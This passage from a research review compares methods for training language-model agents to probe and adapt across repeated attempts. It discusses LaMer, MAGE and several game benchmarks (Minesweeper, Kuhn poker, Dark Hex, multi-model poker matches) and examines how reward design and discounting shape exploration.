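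LaMer also ends a run at the first success, which makes early attempts even more valuable. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds 40% of the time, while a probe uses up the first attempt and guarantees success on the second. With a discount factor of 0.6, the probe is worth 0.6 and three ordinary attempts are worth 0.596, so the agent gains almost nothing from a perfect probe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probe is worth 0.9 and three ordinary attempts are worth 0.73.

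### Did language models learn to accept an early loss?

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the same training algorithm applied to separate attempts. Both started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same number of attempts per update. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
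|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | Separate attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In Minesweeper, LaMer's agent did 8 points worse than the other agent on the first attempt but ended up 19 points ahead. It solved 40% of the boards it had first failed on its second attempt, compared with 6% for the other agent. The mines stay in the same places, so an agent that loses by clicking on one can avoid it next time. LaMer's agent is still ahead, 0.60 to 0.54, when later successes are discounted by 0.6. Training on task reward therefore produced a policy that earned less reward at first but more overall.

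It is harder to tell whether LaMer's agent was deliberately probing. The other agent was trained only to succeed in a single attempt, so one would expect it to do better on first attempts. LaMer's agent also varied its play more, and varied attempts can find a solution by luck. But its memory did affect its success. Jiang and colleagues trained some agents to keep only their written reflections on earlier attempts, and these solved 80.5% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts. Agents that kept only the raw record solved 69.5%.

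The starting model had little of this skill. When the researchers prompted it to reflect on its failures, without training it, its success rate in Minesweeper rose only from 5.5% to 9.8% over three attempts. Most of the skill came from training, although the model could already read and write about its mistakes beforehand.

LaMer's tasks have no opponent, but Yang and colleagues trained their agent to play tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against pools of opponents with fixed strategies. The poker opponents were conservative, aggressive or somewhere in between. The agent had to use earlier games to work out which opponent it was facing. The researchers judged each result against other results with the same kind of opponent, so that the agent wouldn't get credit merely for meeting a weak one. When they mixed the opponents in these comparisons, the success rate in tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

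| Method | Tic-tac-toe, last episode | Kuhn poker, last episode |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a reasoning prompt | 3.9% | 64.8% |
| Training on separate episodes | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| LaMer | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% |

All the reported rates are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 games. If so, the gap between MAGE and LaMer in tic-tac-toe is little more than one standard error, while both did much better than agents trained on separate episodes. MAGE's agent also improved within a run, drawing 81.2% of its first games and all of its last ones against a stronger search program than any it had trained with. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, though, so the agent could see every reply its opponent made without taking a special risk.

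In Kuhn poker, MAGE did no better than training on separate episodes, and only one game in 128 better than the untrained model. Yang and colleagues describe 65.6% as the theoretical upper limit, so there was almost nothing left to gain by adapting. The reason may be their reward, which they describe as 10 points for winning a game and minus 10 for losing it, however many chips are at stake. Folding always loses, so calling can't do worse. Betting is at least as good as passing, because the opponent may fold. An agent that bets and calls with every card therefore does as well as possible against any opponent, and gains nothing by learning how often the opponent bluffs. In Ma and colleagues' version, where chips count, folding a bad card saves a chip, so this information has some value.

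The two studies' results for cumulative reward also differ. When Yang and colleagues replaced their reward with a version like LaMer's, the web-shop agent improved by less than one point over its attempts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer improved by 21 points on the web-shop task. This suggests that other details of training can matter as much as the weights given to the episodes.

### Testing general-purpose models

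Other studies have tested language models without training them for a particular game. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker. In the versions with memory, the models played each opponent in ten runs of 2,000 hands. They received a running summary of earlier play, either alone or with a transcript of recent hands.

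The researchers measured whether the models came closer to a best response as they played more hands. None of the 30 combinations of model, game and memory gave a clear answer, and the measurements were too uncertain to rule out some improvement. Memory did change how the models played. In most of the cases where this could happen, they became less likely to repeat the same action regardless of the situation.

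In Dark Hex, one of the games, players can't see each other's stones on the board and have to give something up to find out where they are. On a scale where 1 means capturing all the available value of information, a player making random moves scored between 0.33 and 0.41. One model scored 0.43 with or without memory, and another scored 0.39 once memory had made its play varied enough to judge, so both were hardly better than chance at getting useful information. All three models are small and none is a reasoning model, so Kingston and colleagues make no claim about language models in general.

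*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on six tasks where experience should help. One was a 120-hand poker match against opponents with fixed, easily exploited habits. The first opponent never folds, so the best strategy is to bet heavily with good cards and never bluff. The opponent changes after hands 20, 50, 60 and 95, and two of the changes bring back an earlier opponent.

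The researchers measured what a model gained from experience by having it play each hand twice, once with its earlier history and once without:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with history}} - r_t^{\text{without history}}$$

A model that plays poker well scores highly on both terms and gains nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view was the best system overall. It captured about a quarter of the improvement available to it across all six tasks, but in poker its results with and without history were nearly the same throughout. There was plenty to gain, since an expert who knew the opponents' strategies would have won about 9.5 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

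Lack of information is an unlikely explanation, at least for the first opponent, because a player who never folds shows its cards in every hand that the model plays to the end. The model had as few as ten hands before some of the changes, and it could win or lose up to 100 big blinds in a single hand, so luck can hide a moderate improvement. Asawa and colleagues also saw models in other tasks keep wrong early conclusions despite feedback, which could happen in poker too. Specialised training may help. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to exploit weak opponents from the history of many hands.

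*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made information even easier to get. Ten leading models of early 2026 played poker against one another in series of 100 hands, with the whole history in view. After each hand, both players saw each other's cards, even if someone had folded, so a model never had to call a bet just to see what its opponent held.

GPT-5.2 did best, winning about 47 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5 mini lost about 95. Luck explains little of this gap, because each pair played 20,000 hands and repeated every series after swapping seats and cards. But the gap reflects how well the models played overall, not just how well they adapted. Grok 4, for instance, came third largely by winning heavily against weak opponents. It might have recognised their weaknesses, but a fixed aggressive style could have produced the same result. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues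 have released records of all the games, so adaptation could be studied by comparing a model's winnings early and late in each series. A stronger test would be to replay the same deals without the history, as Asawa and colleagues did.

### When task reward has been enough

Task reward has worked most reliably where the agent can see the co-player's behaviour without probing. In the three-recipe kitchen and the prisoner's dilemma, the agent had to learn what its observations meant but not how to obtain them, so training could improve its responses in every run.

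When agents did have to act to get information, they usually gave up very little. LIAM's agents could send messages freely, and the cook that held up an ingredient to watch its partner's reaction was even rewarded for picking it up. LaMer's agent accepted a larger early loss in Minesweeper, but still solved 44% of the boards on its first attempt. It gathered information while trying to win, whereas a cook who walks to the lower room can't prepare a dish at the same time.

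The co-players also have to be varied enough to require different responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that trained only with another learner had little reason to learn to distinguish opponents. In MAGE's Kuhn poker, three styles of opponent probably weren't enough, because the same simple strategy was best against all of them.

Finally, it helps if the agent already knows how to use what it finds out, because probing can then increase its reward from the start of training. It might get this skill from a curriculum, from training on other players' games as in PPI, or from recordings of random play as in Rentschler and Roberts' experiments. A general-purpose language model already has some of this skill, but perhaps not much, judging by the untrained model's results in Minesweeper and the 120-hand poker match.
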